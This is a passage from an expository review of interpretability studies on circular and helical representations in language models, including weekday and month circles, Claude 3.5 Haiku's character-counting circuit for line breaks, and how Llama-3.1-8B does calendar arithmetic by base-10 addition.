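Several later studies, including Modell and colleagues (2025), Prieto and colleagues (2026) and Karkada and colleagues (2026), also report circular codes for concepts such as weekdays and months. Bhalla and colleagues build on Karkada's account that curved shapes reflect symmetries in the statistics of the training data.

Suppose text uses nearby weekdays in similar contexts, with a similarity of 1 between a day and itself, 0.6 between adjacent days, 0.3 between days two apart and 0.1 between days three apart. Since similarity depends only on the distance around the week, each row of the seven-by-seven similarity table is the previous row shifted by one place.

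The basic patterns (eigenvectors) of any such table are a constant and pairs of sine and cosine waves. Here, the constant has a strength (eigenvalue) of 3.00, but it has the same value for every day, so it doesn't distinguish them. The waves that go once around the week have a strength of 1.43, and those that go around two or three times have strengths of only 0.32 and 0.25. If a model has room for just two patterns that distinguish the days, the best choice is the sine and cosine that go around once, which place the days on a circle.

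This derivation assumes nothing about calendar arithmetic, so the same statistics could produce a circle in a model whether or not it needs to add days. The weaker waves may also matter because they bend the circle through extra dimensions. Chris Olah suggested that a network might do this to tell nearby points apart.

### Unused shapes and misleading plots

GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle but can hardly do weekday arithmetic. It answered 8 of Engels and colleagues' 49 questions correctly, while random guessing among the seven days would get 7 right on average. GPT-2 may use the circle for something else, such as predicting which day a text will mention next, but the plot doesn't show whether it does.

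Even in a model that can add days to a weekday, the circle may be in the wrong place to explain the answer. Feucht and colleagues found a circle in Llama-3.1-8B at the position of the weekday. At the final token, where the model combines the weekday with the number of days to add, the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle for it until layers 22–25.

Plots of principal components can also fail to show a circle that is present. In layer 25 of Mistral 7B, the answers to weekday questions formed no obvious circle in the top components, because the starting day and the number of days to add also affected the vectors. A clear circle appeared after Engels and colleagues subtracted the part of each vector that these two inputs explained separately.

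The opposite mistake is to see a continuous curve where there are only clusters. The weekday plots for single tokens show seven clusters arranged in a ring, with nothing between neighbouring days. The gaps don't affect an intervention that replaces one day's representation with another's, but steering through them assumes that the points in between represent something.

Two experiments tested whether values not used to fit a curve fall in the right place on it. In Mistral 7B, phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted towards Sunday on the circle of weekdays, and phrases such as "very late on Monday" shifted towards Tuesday. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a period-100 helix without the numbers ending in 3, then projected those numbers onto it. The omitted numbers landed roughly in the right places, with 93 between 89 and 95.

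The number result is good evidence for a continuous curve, but the weekday result is harder to interpret. The average of the Monday and Tuesday vectors would also lie between the two days, at the midpoint of the straight line that joins them. With seven days on a circle, that midpoint is 90% of the radius from the center, so in a noisy plot it would be hard to distinguish from a point on the curve.

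## Circuit analysis: how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to break lines

GPT-2's weekday circle showed that a model can have a clean curved representation without using it for the obvious task. To find out whether a model uses a curve, a researcher can trace one behaviour from input to output. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, breaking lines in fixed-width text. They found curves at nearly every step. Each curve lies in a flat subspace of a few dimensions, so a subspace swap could have found it if applied in the right place with a large enough *k*.

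### The task

Source code, email archives and court rulings often keep every line below a fixed number of characters. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a newline whenever the next word would not fit. Its input is a list of token numbers, which don't include each token's length.

In the main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which takes 9 characters with its space and would bring the line to 51. Haiku should therefore break the line, and it gives the newline a probability of 0.79. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, so no break is needed.

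The prompt doesn't state the limit. One earlier line has 49 characters, and adding the next word, "the", would have made 53, so that line shows only that the limit is between 49 and 52. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines such clues, but they did test whether it adapts to different widths. They removed the newlines from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

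They began with a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns one dictionary for several layers. It had 10 million features. They then drew an attribution graph, which shows which features raise or lower the activation of others on a given prompt. On the aluminum prompt, features for the current position and for the previous line's width activated features for the distance to the end of the line. Those features and the ones for the planned next word then activated features that predict a newline.

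### Adding up token lengths

The model's token embeddings contain the length of each token. The average embeddings for lengths of 1 to 14 characters lie roughly on a circle and also oscillate in a third dimension. Attention heads then add these lengths up.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the principle with a single imaginary head. By default, it puts all its attention on the last newline, and it moves a fixed share, say 0.05, to each token after the newline. The newline contributes nothing to the output. Each token contributes a vector in one fixed direction, with a length equal to the token's number of characters. After tokens of 4, 6 and 3 characters, the output has length 0.05 × (4 + 6 + 3) = 0.65 in that direction. The head counts correctly for up to 20 tokens, at which point it has no attention left on the newline to move.

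The real model divides the line among several heads. Five heads in the first layer do most of the early counting, and each attends to the newline for a different number of tokens before spreading its attention over recent ones. For example, one head attends to the newline for about four tokens. During that time it writes in the directions for counts of 5 to 20 and suppresses those for 30 to 80, because so few tokens can't fill a long line. When it no longer attends to the newline at all, its default estimate is about 40 characters, or eight tokens of five characters each. Tokens shorter than four characters lower this estimate, and tokens of five or more raise it.

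As the character count grows, the output of each first-layer head moves almost along a straight line. The heads use different directions and cover different stretches of the text line, so their sum bends. For example, if one head moved the activation vector to the right over the first 20 characters and another moved it upwards over the next 20, the combined path would turn a corner. Second-layer heads use the first layer's result to refine the estimate. The five first-layer heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from both layers reach 0.97. Attention affects the representation of the count four times as much as the MLPs do.

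### The count and the line width

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the averages. The averages form something like a helix in the first three components and twist in a more complicated way in the other three.

The crosscoder has ten features for this count, each active over one range, such as 35 to 55 characters. The ranges overlap and grow wider further along the line. Two features are active for most character counts, and interpolating between neighbouring features reproduces the curve closely. Crosscoders of three different sizes divided the curve similarly. This division is tidier than the diluted SAE features that Bhalla and colleagues found for other curves in Llama.

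The model represents line width separately, on newline tokens. At each newline, a partly different set of heads counts the characters since the previous newline, and the result lies on a similar curve. Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest width, or an average that favours recent lines.

### Why the curve bends, and what limits its dimension

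The simplest way to store a count would be as a single number, which would place 150 values along one line. Either neighbouring values would be too close to tell apart under noise, or the vectors for high counts would be very large. Normalisation makes this worse because it rescales the vectors and squeezes together the values near each end of a long line.

Comparing three codes whose vectors are no longer than 1 shows how much bending helps. The first is a straight line from −1 to 1. The second is a circle that places the count *c* at an angle of 1.8*c* degrees, so a full turn takes 200 characters. The third adds another circle that turns three times as fast, and shrinks both so that the total length is still 1.

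| Code | Dimensions | Distance between neighbouring counts |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.013 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.031 |
| Slow circle and fast circle | 4 | 0.070 |
| A separate axis for every count | 150 | 1.41 |

The last code separates the counts best, but it takes up 150 dimensions that the model could use for other features. It also makes 42 as different from 43 as from 143, so an estimate that is nearly right is no more useful than one that is far off. Extra dimensions that separated 42 from 43 perfectly would be of little use, because the model's own estimates are imprecise. Probes that choose among all 150 counts are typically off by 5 characters.

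Gurnee and colleagues make the trade-off precise by starting from an ideal pattern, in which the vector for each count is similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. In their example this takes 150 dimensions. The best five-dimensional approximation keeps only the five eigenvectors of the similarity matrix with the largest eigenvalues, and it produces a rippled curve. As counts get further apart, their similarity now drops below zero and then rises again, instead of falling smoothly to zero. They call this ringing. It also occurs in the four-dimensional code in the table, where the cosine similarity of two counts falls to −0.27 when they are 37 characters apart and climbs back to 0.27 at 63. Haiku's own count vectors show ringing too, as did a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and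 repelled the rest.

This argument explains why a curve in a few dimensions should ripple, but not why the number of dimensions is six. The calculation takes the similarity pattern and the number of dimensions as inputs, and the figure of six for Haiku depends on the choice to stop at 95% of the variance. The argument does suggest that a variable with fewer values needs fewer dimensions. The number of characters remaining is consistent with this, since Gurnee and colleagues studied it only below 40 and two components capture 92% of its variance.

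### How boundary heads compare the count with the width

The model uses attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads to compare the character count at the current token with the line width stored on an earlier newline. The query comes from the current token and the key from the newline. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and a width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but their cosine similarity is then only about 0.25. After a boundary head applies its query and key maps, the highest similarity is close to 1 and occurs when the width is slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends to the newline when the line is almost full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

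The four-dimensional code shows how one linear map can do this for every width. Let the map rotate the query by eight characters' worth, which is 14.4 degrees on the slow circle and 43.2 on the fast one. The query for a count of 42 then lands exactly on the key for a width of 50, and their dot product is 1. The same map matches 92 with 100. At a count of 20 in a 50-character line, the dot product is only 0.14. (The slow circle alone would give 0.77, so the fast one makes the head much more selective.)

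With a straight-line code, a linear map could only stretch or shrink the count, and the dot product would be proportional to count times width. At a count of 42, the dot product would be twice as large for a width of 100 as for a width of 50, even though the end of the line would be much further away.

A linear map can slide a whole curve along itself if the curve is built from a sum of circles, but Gurnee and colleagues note that no such map exists for most highly curved shapes, including those in their simulation. Haiku's curve is close to a sum of circles, which explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components. The need to compare counts may therefore shape the curve, along with the need to save space.

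The first boundary head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters remaining in the line as with 17, so that head alone is not enough to determine how many remain. Two other heads in the same layer have different offsets, and their outputs change most between 10 and 20 characters remaining and between 5 and 15, respectively. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but the sum of the three follows a curve in two dimensions, with a separate, evenly spaced point for each number of characters remaining.

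### Deciding whether the next word fits

In the example, 50 − 42 leaves 8 characters. At about 90% of its depth, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token as curves in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and neither curve bends much. A simplified plot has characters remaining on the horizontal axis and token length on the vertical axis. "Aluminum" with its space is at (8, 9), and "tin" with its space is at (8, 4). The model should break the line for points above the diagonal where the two numbers are equal, and continue it for points below.

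This decision depends only on the difference between two numbers, so a linear readout can make it. No such readout exists for the two truth values in the hierarchical equality task. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a linear boundary to average activation vectors and tested it on real text. It reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning that 91% of the time, a position where the line should break scored higher than one where it should not. Some of the errors come from the model's prediction of the next word rather than from its character count.

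The attribution graph contains the same step. Its most influential feature is active when the next word would exceed the limit. This feature makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely, and its two main inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and a boundary feature. Other features suppress the newline when the next word only just fits. This part of the account is less complete than the account of counting. Gurnee and colleagues expect another mechanism for words of several tokens, and they found that the model does not simply shift probability to the newline from every word that is too long.

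### Changing the count inside the model

Gurnee and colleagues used two kinds of intervention to test whether the model uses the curve. First, they zeroed the activity in the count subspace at a single early layer. The model's prediction error rose sharply where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. Removing a random subspace of the same size had little effect. A subspace found with principal components could also contain other features, but this seems less of a problem here because the count is present at almost every token.

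Removing a subspace shows that something in it matters, but not that the positions on the curve mean what they seem to. The second test was more specific. At the end of the aluminum prompt, the researchers replaced the count of 42 with another count *c*:

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average activation vector for that count. They did this at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring early layers, and kept the two counts consistent with each other. Restricting the change to the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

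This edit, like the onion edit, requires the experimenter to know the current value, which an ordinary swap does not. It also keeps whatever made this prompt differ from the average for 42, which a swap would overwrite.

The same two tests also worked on the two-dimensional subspace that represents the characters remaining in the line. Removing it mainly harmed the prediction of newlines, and substituting another distance changed the probability of a newline in the aluminum prompt. There is therefore causal evidence for two separate steps of the circuit.

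### Inserting characters that mislead the model

A third test changed only the text. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to the string "@@" in records of code changes, where it marks a new starting point. If those heads do the counting, "@@" should disrupt the count in ordinary prose too. The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it, and this disrupted the model's newline prediction.

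To see whether any odd string would do this, they tried 180 two-character sequences in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a newline somewhat but left it as the top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction badly, and nearly all of these were code symbols or delimiters, such as ">>" and "}}". Sequences that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to affect the prediction more.

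This evidence is weaker than evidence from a direct intervention, since an inserted string can affect the model in other ways. But every activation vector in the test comes from an actual input, so the test can't fail by creating activations that no input produces, as an artificial patch can. The researchers also predicted the "@@" effect from the circuit before they observed it.

### What linear methods could have found

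Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the task using only probes and patching, and made little progress. In hindsight, they had looked for the wrong variable, because their probes mixed the current position with the line width. They also had not expected the width to be stored only on newlines, and had started with probes that read a single direction. They learned which variables to look for, and where, from the crosscoder's features.

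A researcher who already knew this could have used a linear method. Swapping the six-dimensional subspace should exchange almost the whole count, and DAS could probably find such a subspace if the researcher chose the right variable and the right token. Nobody has reported that experiment on Haiku. If the researcher instead looked for line width at the current token, DAS would give a false negative for any value of *k*.

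A single direction would have been misleading in a different way, because it decodes the count very well. A linear probe after layer 1 has an R² of 0.985, which implies a typical error of 4 or 5 characters, depending on how common each count is in the data. That makes it about as accurate as the probes that choose among 150 counts. As with GPT-J's numbers, a good linear fit doesn't mean that the model stores the count on a line.

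An intervention on one direction would do worse, as on the weekday circle. If an experimenter tries to change a count of 42 to 20 by swapping only the first coordinate of the slow circle, the result is (0.81, 0.97), which is at the angle for a count of 28. The model would act as if the count had changed, but by the wrong amount, and the experimenter might conclude that the count is only partly represented there.

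### Reproductions in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers have looked for the same curve in other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and tested several model families. The table gives the share of newlines that each model predicted correctly, the layer where a linear probe read the count best, the probe's R², and how much of the variance among the average vectors three principal components captured.

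| Model | Correct newlines | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Pythia-410M | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Pythia-160M | 36% | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

The models that broke lines well had smooth curves ordered by count, much like Haiku's. Size did not determine which models did this, since Pythia-410M broke lines far better than the largest GPT-2. A count that a probe can read is also not enough for a model to break lines well. The probe worked slightly better on the smaller of the two Pythia models, even though that model predicted far fewer newlines than the larger one.

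T-Tech's results differ from the original in two ways. In Haiku the count was highly readable after layer 1, but in the open models the best layer was never among the first two. Three dimensions captured nearly all the variance in the open models, while in Haiku it took six to capture 95%. The data may explain part of the second difference, because T-Tech used one line width and Gurnee and colleagues used many.

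T-Tech did not intervene on the models. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama-3.1-8B. They found a helix in layer 5, with 96.8% of the variance in three components. Removing those components increased the average error in line-break position from 7.6 to 22.5 characters for 150-character lines. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace had almost no effect.

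They also fitted a helix by training linear probes to read the count and its position on a circle. Removing the probes' directions had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, although the count probe had an R² of 0.86. This is probably because the probes found directions for reading the count, while the principal components follow the directions along which the model writes it. An experimenter who removed only the probes' directions could have wrongly concluded that Llama does not use the count.

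The exact shape of the helix is less certain. In both studies, Llama's curve made one full turn in about 155 characters, which is close to the length of the longest line in the data. When Todd and colleagues extended the range to 300 characters, the curve did not make a second turn in the same dimensions, and an ideal helix explained 18% of the variance, down from 69%. The period probably reflects the range of counts the researchers analysed.

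Todd and colleagues then trained Llama to make its layer 5 activations fit an ideal helix, without training it on the correct output. Its average error over widths up to 300 fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. The helical shape added little, because the error fell to 7.9 when they instead trained the model so that the plain count could be read with a single probe. Copying only the improved helix coordinates back into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so most of the benefit arose outside the three dimensions they had targeted.

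*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) found close counterparts to the boundary heads in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Three heads in one layer respond at different distances from the end of a sentence of a requested length. Their keys and queries lie on curves that match where the position equals the target length, with the same ringing as in Haiku. The heads are also active near the end of DNA sequences, embedded tweets and table cells. Two of the three authors also worked on the Haiku study, so the paper is not a fully independent confirmation.

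In one test, Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and replaced the activation vectors at the strings' closing marks with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that a third string would end at about the shorter length. So the model stores the length at the closing marks, as Haiku stores line width on newlines. But because they replaced whole activation vectors, the test doesn't show which dimensions store the length.

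Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied other ordered quantities (bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers) in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They found one-dimensional curves for quantities that a model can work out from the tokens, but higher-dimensional or incoherent shapes for others. For bracket depth and table column, a single component held more than 90% of the variance in the middle and later layers, so those curves are nearly straight, and an intervention on one direction might work. The size of a number took four or five components and showed no clear order. Heads in Qwen3-4B twisted the indentation curve 4 to 10 times as strongly as heads in the Gemma models, so models with similar curves may still compute with them differently.

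The curve seems to develop together with the ability to break lines. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to break lines at one fixed width. The counting curve appeared abruptly during training, when the model began to break lines accurately.

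## Intervention: whether models compute with their weekday and month circles

Claude 3.5 Haiku computes with its counting curve to break lines, but a model could have a circle of months without using it for calendar arithmetic. Two studies tested this on questions such as which month comes six months after August. Engels and colleagues concluded that models use their circles to answer. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B instead turns the month into a number, adds in base 10, and converts the sum back into a month. The results conflict less than they seem to because the interventions targeted different steps.

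### Moving a day around its circle

Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". With offsets of up to one full cycle, there are 49 weekday questions and 144 month questions. Mistral 7B answered 31 weekday questions and 125 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143.

They intervened at the token for the starting day or month. They first reduced the activation vectors to five principal components, then trained a linear probe to send each day to its place on a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they computed

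h′ = h̄ + Q(c_Thursday − c̄).

Here h̄ is the average activation vector over all the prompts, c̄ is its position in the plane of the circle, c_Thursday is Thursday's ideal point, and Q turns a displacement in the plane back into an activation vector. Unlike a subspace swap, this patch uses only the label "Thursday" rather than activations from a run on a source question, and it replaces everything outside the plane with an average. The point on the circle is therefore the only information about the starting day left at that token.

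Engels and colleagues made 294 such patches for weekdays and 1,584 for months. They scored the patches by the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, so a lower score means a stronger effect. In early layers, patching the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a question about the new day, especially for weekdays. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the final token. On their conference slides, the researchers concluded that the circle is causal.

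The circular patch usually beat a swap of all five principal components, but this does not show that linear swaps are unsuited to circles. The swap left the rest of the vector unchanged, including any other information about the original day, while the patch averaged that information out.

Two further tests make it more likely that the models use this plane. In layer 5 of Mistral, the researchers tried points all over the plane, and the model's answer depended on the point's angle. They also repeated the patch with the plane they had found from their SAE clusters in layer 8, which they had not fitted to these questions. This SAE plane scored −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the trained probe. In layer 6, the SAE plane still scored −2.32, while the probe trained on layer 8 had almost no effect (0.03).

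### What the patch leaves open

Engels and colleagues called the circles the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. In an appendix, they suggested more tentatively that the models might produce the answer with a "clock" or "pizza" algorithm. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, other researchers had proposed these two algorithms as rival explanations of how small transformers do modular addition. The clock algorithm adds angles. If January is at 0 degrees and each month adds 30, August is at 210. Adding six months, or 180 degrees, gives 390, which is the same angle as 30 degrees, the position of February.

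The patch doesn't test this suggestion, because it changes which month the question is about, and any algorithm would need that information. If later layers used the circle only to look up that August is the eighth month, the patch would work just as well. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous dial, which would be enough for a lookup.

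Researchers also had reason to expect a clock before looking for one. Jake Mendel (2024) warned in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* of a streetlight effect, in which people who knew about circular addition in small models were primed to notice circles in large ones.

### Linear subspaces at the final token

Feucht and colleagues looked instead at the final token, where the model has to combine the month with the offset. They used DAS to search for the starting month, the offset and the answer, before and after the MLP in each layer. They did the same for weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock, and plain sums of two numbers up to 100. The change came at layer 18, and the table gives the IIA for the best subspace at that layer.

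| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% | 8 |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 8 |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% | 14–16 |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% | 15–16 |

The paper's text reports an IIA above 95% for the inputs to the calendar and clock tasks, though two of the six values are slightly below that. Just after the MLP, the IIA for the starting month drops by about 80 points, so much of the combining of inputs seems to happen in this MLP.

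Plain addition is the exception. Llama gets 97% of these sums right, yet no subspace cleanly isolates either number before the MLP. Feucht and colleagues say only that the inputs seem more "fused". One possible reason is that the model writes both numbers into the same directions, since order doesn't matter in a sum. No subspace would then hold the first number alone, as with two items in an onion code. Another possible reason is that earlier layers have already begun to add the numbers. The low score would be a false negative only under the first explanation.

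The DAS results also don't show what the answer's subspace stores. It could hold 14, which later layers turn into February, or it could already hold February. Swapping the subspace changes the answer to February in both cases. A researcher who stopped at a high IIA would have found the right subspace but could have mislabeled the variable.

The probe did not find the answer's circle at the final token before layers 22–25, which is some evidence against a clock. But it searched only the top five principal components, and in Mistral the answer's circle appeared only after Engels and colleagues subtracted the effects of the inputs.

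Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, made a similar subtraction in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model, for example, which month comes as long after May as March does after January. They split each activation vector at the final token into parts that depend on one month, on a pair of months, or on all three together. The three-way part became organised by the answer month around layers 17–18, and removing it after those layers sharply lowered accuracy. So for this related task, calendar structure does exist at the depth where the circular probe detected none. But their measure treats 14 and 2 as the same month, so it can't show whether the model also tells them apart.

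### Patches between month questions and sums

The best evidence for base-10 addition comes from patching between tasks. Feucht and colleagues reasoned that if the model answers "six months after August" by computing 6 + 8 = 14, the same subspace should hold 14 in both that question and the prompt "6+8=". They joined the two tasks' answer subspaces and swapped the contents of the joined subspace between tasks at layer 18.

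In one direction, the intervention copied the sum from "6+8=" into an unrelated month question, which should make the model answer February. This worked at least 40% of the time on all three calendar and clock tasks. For months, it worked about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention.

In the other direction, copying from a month question into an addition prompt made the model give the predicted number, or a number exactly 100 higher, in over 60% of cases. The sums in month questions are small, so the model may never set the hundreds digit there. The model never answered the addition prompt with a month.

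The patch also produced different numbers for questions with the same answer, such as those with sums of 3 and 15, which both mean March. If the subspace had held only a position on a 12-month circle, the numbers would have been identical. For months questions that Llama had answered incorrectly, the patch still revealed the correct sum (for example, 30 for "twenty months after October") 63% of the time.

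Weekdays fit less neatly because they have no standard numbering. Patching worked best with Monday numbered 5, while a later steering experiment worked best with Saturday numbered 0. Feucht and colleagues admit that this is messy and do not claim to know how Llama numbers the days. The two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, and the steering experiment changed only features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10, which have the same values for 0 and 10.

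They also note that Llama-3.1-8B makes more mistakes when the answer passes the end of the year. If the model computed on a circle, four months after November should be no harder to find than four months after January. Their figures imply that, for offsets of up to 12, the model correctly answered all 66 questions that stay within the year but only about two-thirds of the 78 that run into the next year. This is weaker evidence than the patches, because Llama 3 8B got 77 of the same 78 right in the earlier study. The gap could be due to the different prompts and scoring or to the different models.

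### The sum is on circles too

The model stores the base-10 sum on circles, not on a line. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on addition prompts to read the sine and cosine of the sum for every period up to 150. Periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 stood out, much like those in the number helix. When they applied the same probes to month, weekday and hour questions, the sums again lay on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 7, 12 or 24.

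The table shows how the angles on each circle add up for "six months after August". The last column gives the angles for April, the fourth month.

| Period | August (8) | Six | Sum (14) | April (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 288° |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 144° |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° | 72° |

Periods 2, 5 and 10 give only the last digit, so the model needs something else, such as period 20, to tell 14 from 4. The short periods make the code more precise. Two of the neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified track whether the sum is odd or even, and setting both to zero shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

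These circles may also explain how many dimensions DAS needs. Periods 2 to 20 take seven dimensions if counted as in the number helix, and period 50 brings the total to nine. The search for months stopped at eight, which may be one reason the months answer had the lowest IIA.

### Twenty-eight neurons

To find out how the MLP computes the sum, Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output lies largely in the answer's subspace for addition. They found 28, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons. Almost all the neurons that write to the answer's subspace in the other tasks are among these. The 28 neurons fall into clusters by period, and each cluster writes to the circle with the same period.

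Each neuron multiplies two readings of the activation vector. This suits circular addition, because cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, which is a difference of two products. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading responds mainly to the starting value and the other mainly to the offset. The neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points to roughly the right place on each circle, though no single neuron performs the circular addition.

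The next table gives the model's accuracy after two interventions on layer 18, with offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | No intervention | The 28 neurons set to zero | All other MLP neurons in the layer set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |

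The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution. But without them the model still does much better than guessing, so other parts of the network must be able to do some of the computation.

### Steering the sum

Feucht and colleagues then used the addition probes to change the sum directly. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, so moving the activation vector to the angles for 6 on each circle should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over all the questions, these edits moved probability to the intended month, day or hour.

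To get this result, the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than the model had made them. The edit was also unreliable on individual questions, working for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failing on "three months after January". Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, published a plainer account of the study, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, which calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The steering shows that later layers respond to these circles, but not that circles of normal size carry the whole sum. The patches between tasks are stronger evidence about the subspace as a whole, because they insert values the model itself produced.

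### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies' findings mostly agree. Feucht and colleagues also found the circle across layers at the token for the starting month, where Engels and colleagues had intervened. Both studies place the combining step in the MLPs at the final token. Engels and colleagues found the answer at around layers 20–25, but they were looking for a day or month, which should appear only after layer 18 if the model first computes a sum there. In both studies, the models did badly when asked outright for a sum modulo 7 or 12, which makes sense if they add normally and then look up which month a number like 14 stands for.

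The papers disagree about the algorithm. Base-10 addition rules out a 12-month clock as the main mechanism for these questions in Llama-3.1-8B, though the model may well use something like a clock on each of the shorter circles. It does not rule out a 12-month clock in Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B. Levy and Geva found circles for decimal digits in both, so these models have number representations suited to base-10 addition, but nobody has shown that they use them to add months. Feucht and colleagues do not claim that their mechanism extends to other models or to questions that count backwards, and they did not work out how Llama-3.1-8B turns 14 into February.

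Here the visible circle suggested the wrong algorithm, while linear subspaces led the researchers to the sum. But they needed patches between tasks to learn that the variable was a number. Knowing the geometry also helped. Goodfire writes that the team would not have discovered the mechanism without earlier work on how models represent numbers as circles. Because each circle lies in a plane, a swap with enough dimensions can move the whole set at once.

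Other models also contain orderly shapes that they don't seem to need. In the three-month task, Arora and colleagues found that the part of the activation vector for each of the three pairs of months was organised by the difference between the two months. Removing the part for the pair that defines the gap sharply lowered accuracy in the middle layers, but removing either of the others had little effect. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has curved number representations, but that changing simpler linear ones was enough to control how it compared numbers.

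It is still unclear whether Llama-3.1-8B gets the number 8 from August's position on the month circle. One could test this by using the circular patch to move August to September at the month token, then copying the result at layer 18 into an addition prompt. If the model answered 15 instead of 14, the month circle would be supplying the input for base-10 addition.

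## Steering experiments: a fitted curve against a straight line

When Feucht and colleagues steered Llama's sums, they checked only whether the answer changed. A steering experiment can also track the outputs along the way. If we move an activation vector gradually from Monday to Thursday, the model might name Tuesday and Wednesday in between, or it might do something it never does on ordinary text. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found that following a fitted curve gives more natural outputs than following a straight line. Gupta and colleagues found little sign that the weekday ring represents anything between one day and the next. These findings can both be true, because a curve can pass through the points that represent days even if the points between them represent nothing.

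### Cutting across the circle

On the unit circle of weekdays, Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.05, 0.22), which is 0.22 from the centre, while every point on the arc is at a distance of 1. The midpoints of the line and the arc have the same angle, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

How much this matters depends on how the later layers use the vector. If they used only its angle, the straight path would still give the days in the right order, but Tuesday and Wednesday would each be the closest day for only 14% of the path, compared with a third of the arc. If a linear readout scored each day by how far the vector points towards it, the scores would also be nearly equal around the middle of the straight path, because the vector is short there. Tuesday and Wednesday score 0.68 more than Monday and Thursday at the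 midpoint of the arc, but only 0.15 more at the midpoint of the straight path, so other influences on the output could easily outweigh this difference.

The problem almost disappears for neighbouring days, because the midpoint of the line between them is 0.90 from the centre. It doesn't arise in a subspace swap, which doesn't pass through the middle. A failure of straight-line steering is therefore not the kind of false negative that DAS can produce.

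### Fitting the two curves

Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They recorded the activation vector at the last token in layer 28 of 32, where the answer has already formed, and built a curve for each task:

1. They used principal components to reduce the vectors to 64 dimensions.
2. They averaged the vectors from all questions with the same answer, which gave one average for each day.
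3. They fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, exactly through the averages. For days and months, the curve closes into a loop.

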